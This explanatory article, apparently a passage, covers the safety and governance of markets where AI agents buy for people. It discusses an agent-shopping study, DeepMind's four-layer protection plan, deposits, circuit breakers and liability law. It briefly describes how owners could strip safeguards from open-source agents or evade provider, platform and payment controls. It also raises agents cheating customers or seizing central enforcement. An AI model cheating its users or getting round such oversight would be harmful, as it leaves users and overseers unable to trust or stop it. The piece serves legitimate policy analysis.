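Nadia's agent could pay €280 when a suitable ticket was available for €180, and every check would still pass. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) studies how well agents choose, using a simulated market built at Microsoft in which some agents represented customers and others represented restaurants or building contractors. The larger version of the restaurant market had 100 customers and 300 restaurants.

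Each customer wanted certain dishes and amenities, such as outdoor seating. A purchase that met every requirement was worth twice the average price of the dishes, and any other purchase was worth nothing. If the average price was $10, a suitable meal for $10 left the customer $10 better off, while an $8 meal at a restaurant without outdoor seating left the customer $8 worse off.

When the market gave each agent the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result. Agents that had to search for themselves did worse, though the commercial models still did better than buying from the cheapest restaurant with the right dishes.

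When the number of search results rose from 3 to 100, the customers' total benefit fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its lowest reasoning setting, and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many they could see. They also strongly favoured the first offer they received, which gave speed an advantage of 10 to 30 times over quality.

These models are more than a year old, so the figures are weak evidence of how well current agents shop. Testing for the preference for early offers is still worthwhile, because sellers could exploit it by replying faster. A market could remove the incentive to reply first by holding all offers until a fixed time, then delivering them together in random order. Nadia can do something similar by telling the booking agent to collect offers for ten minutes before it compares them.

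### How others learn of bad conduct

If the booking agent cheats Nadia, other customers should be able to find out. A score attached to the agent itself won't ensure this, because its owner can register a new agent with a clean record. An owner with 88 accounts, the average on Moltbook, could also have them praise one another.

Tomašev and colleagues propose that every agent, including those created by other agents, have a permanent identifier tied to the verified legal identity of its owner. A bad record would then follow the owner, whether a person or a company.

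Another proposal is to have agents pay a deposit before they take on important work and lose it if they cheat. Suppose a dishonest booking agent gains €50 from each fake ticket and the market catches one fake in five. If the owner keeps the €50 even when the agent is caught, the deposit must exceed €50 ÷ 0.2 = €250 to make cheating unprofitable on average. Large companies can afford such deposits more easily than individuals, so the rule could push small owners out of the market.

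Someone also has to decide whether an agent cheated. Tomašev and colleagues suggest using an independent AI judge for cases that ordinary code can't assess, but they warn that people could manipulate the judge.

Tying agents to legal identities also puts privacy at risk, since it could create a record of everything people's agents do. As a compromise, a registry could keep owners' names confidential and reveal them only under a court order.

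### Who can halt the system

Moltbook's operator could act quickly because the whole site ran on one database. Wiz reported the flaw at 22:06 UTC, and the last of four fixes was in place by 01:00. The operator also temporarily took the site offline and reset every agent's key, according to VKTR's *Moltbook, "the homepage for the agent internet"*.

A chain of tasks is harder to stop. Nadia can cancel her task with the booking agent, but this doesn't automatically cancel the agent's task with the airline. Tomašev and colleagues argue that a stop control needs a record of all the work an agent has handed to others. The expiry date on Nadia's mandates is a partial safeguard, because the bank will reject new purchases after Thursday even if an agent keeps trying.

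For a whole market, they propose automatic "circuit breakers" like those on stock exchanges. If activity rose suddenly, the market would first raise fees or limit how often certain agents can act, and would pause everything only if that failed. Small fees could also discourage floods of messages. At a tenth of a cent each, 50 messages would cost Nadia 5 cents, while the 2.4 million requests that agents made in Anthropic's job-queue experiment would have cost €2,400.

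### DeepMind's four layers and open-source software

These proposals are part of a plan with four layers of protection. Tomašev and colleagues designed it mainly for patchwork AGI, but say it would also help with less capable agents.

| Layer | Examples | If an owner removes safeguards from an open-source agent |
|---|---|---|
| Market design | Verified owners, deposits, fees and automatic pauses | Still works in markets that exclude agents without them |
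| Safety of each agent | Resistance to hostile text, a sandbox and a stop control | The owner can weaken or remove most of it |
| Monitoring | Live tracking of transactions, human overseers and tools for investigating incidents | Covers only activity on monitored services |
| Regulation | Liability, standards and insurance | Still applies if the authorities can identify the owner |

The plan relies on the layers failing for different reasons. If each layer misses 10% of harmful acts and the failures are independent, only one act in 10,000 gets past all four. If an owner removes the agent's own safeguards, one in 1,000 gets past the remaining three. If the agent also deals outside any organised or monitored market, only regulation is left and one in ten gets through. Regulation mostly works after the harm has happened.

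Tomašev and colleagues want agents to trade in a controlled environment, connected to the open internet and real financial systems only through guarded links. This is the proposal's largest mismatch with open-source agents, because personal agents such as OpenClaw already use ordinary email and websites. Their owners would join a controlled market only if it offered something they couldn't get elsewhere, such as access to banks and airlines.

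Safer agents may also be slower and more expensive, which would put them at a disadvantage. Tomašev and colleagues hope that customers will pay more for agents with a safety certificate. That could work for bookings, where Nadia bears the loss if something goes wrong. It is less likely to work when the harm falls on strangers, because customers would be paying to protect someone else.

The plan also needs some central enforcement, and Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that powerful people or the agents could take control of it. Open-source software has the opposite problem, since anyone can delete the approval checks from their own copy of OpenClaw, and neither Steinberger nor the OpenClaw Foundation can switch off everyone's copies.

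The controls that still work are those that run on someone else's computers:

| Who has control | What they can do | How an owner could avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Close an account or train the model to refuse | Use an open-weights model or illegally resold access |
| Platform, such as an email service | Suspend an agent or limit how much it sends | Open new accounts or move elsewhere |
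| Payment service | Refuse payments without a valid permission | Use stolen accounts or a currency that no company controls |
| Registry | Remove a harmful skill or withdraw an agent's badge | Install skills from elsewhere and deal with people who don't check badges |

Payment services are probably best placed to set rules for commercial dealings, because most sellers want money they can put in a bank. They have no influence over an agent that spreads lies or breaks into computers without buying anything. An agent that runs on an open-weights model and its owner's mail server could avoid nearly all of these controls. The people it contacts could still block it, but otherwise stopping it would require finding its owner.

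### What governments have done

In March 2026, China's government restricted the use of OpenClaw at state agencies, state-owned companies and banks. Its concerns included leaks, unauthorised deletion of data and high energy use. Around the same time, local governments in several Chinese technology and manufacturing centres announced measures to build an industry around the software. The two policies are compatible because the restrictions apply to certain workplaces, not the software itself. The restrictions are easier to enforce than a general ban, since an employer can control what runs on its office computers.

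The United States has concentrated on standards. In January 2026, the National Institute of Standards and Technology asked for advice on securing agents, and the next month it launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative that covers security, identity and open protocols. The institute's standards are voluntary unless a customer, an insurer or another agency requires them.

The law already makes people responsible for many of their agents' actions. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, software agents can form a contract even if no person reviewed it. If Nadia lived in one of those states, she would probably be bound by a purchase her agent made within the limits she set, even if she regretted it.

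Companies are also responsible for what their agents tell customers. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger who was denied a reduced fare because he had followed its chatbot's wrong advice. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A similar California law, in effect since January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously to avoid liability.

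The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, so people can claim for injury, damaged property or lost personal data without proving negligence. It doesn't cover purely financial losses, such as the cost of a wrongly booked ticket. It also exempts open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, though a company that builds such software into a commercial product can be liable for its defects. Someone harmed by a volunteer's code may therefore have a claim only against the owner who ran it.

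Responsibility is hardest to assign when several parties could be at fault. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, asked in an AFP report republished by The Star whether an agent misbehaves because of bad design or because its user told it to. For purchases, AP2's signed records could help answer this by showing what Nadia approved and what her agent then bought. They wouldn't settle who has to pay, and there would be no such record for Luo's dating profile. Tomašev and colleagues suggest treating a group of agents as a single legal entity, like a company, but a loose group of agents might not have a company's assets or address.

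### The research fund

Much of this still needs research. In June 2026, Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) announced a joint fund of up to $10 million with Schmidt Sciences, the Cooperative AI Foundation, Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency and Google's charitable arm. Technion's *Schmidt Sciences* (2026) lists DeepMind's four-layer paper as one of three papers that inspired the fund.

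The Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* offered grants of up to $300,000 or up to $1 million. Applications closed on 9 August, so the projects have had little time to produce results.

The Cooperative AI Foundation has a fund for research on agents deployed by different parties. Its *$10m Fund for Multi-Agent Safety* notes that most current systems still have a single owner. The agents in most of the recent group experiments also had a single owner, so researchers know least about situations in which no one can give orders to every agent.
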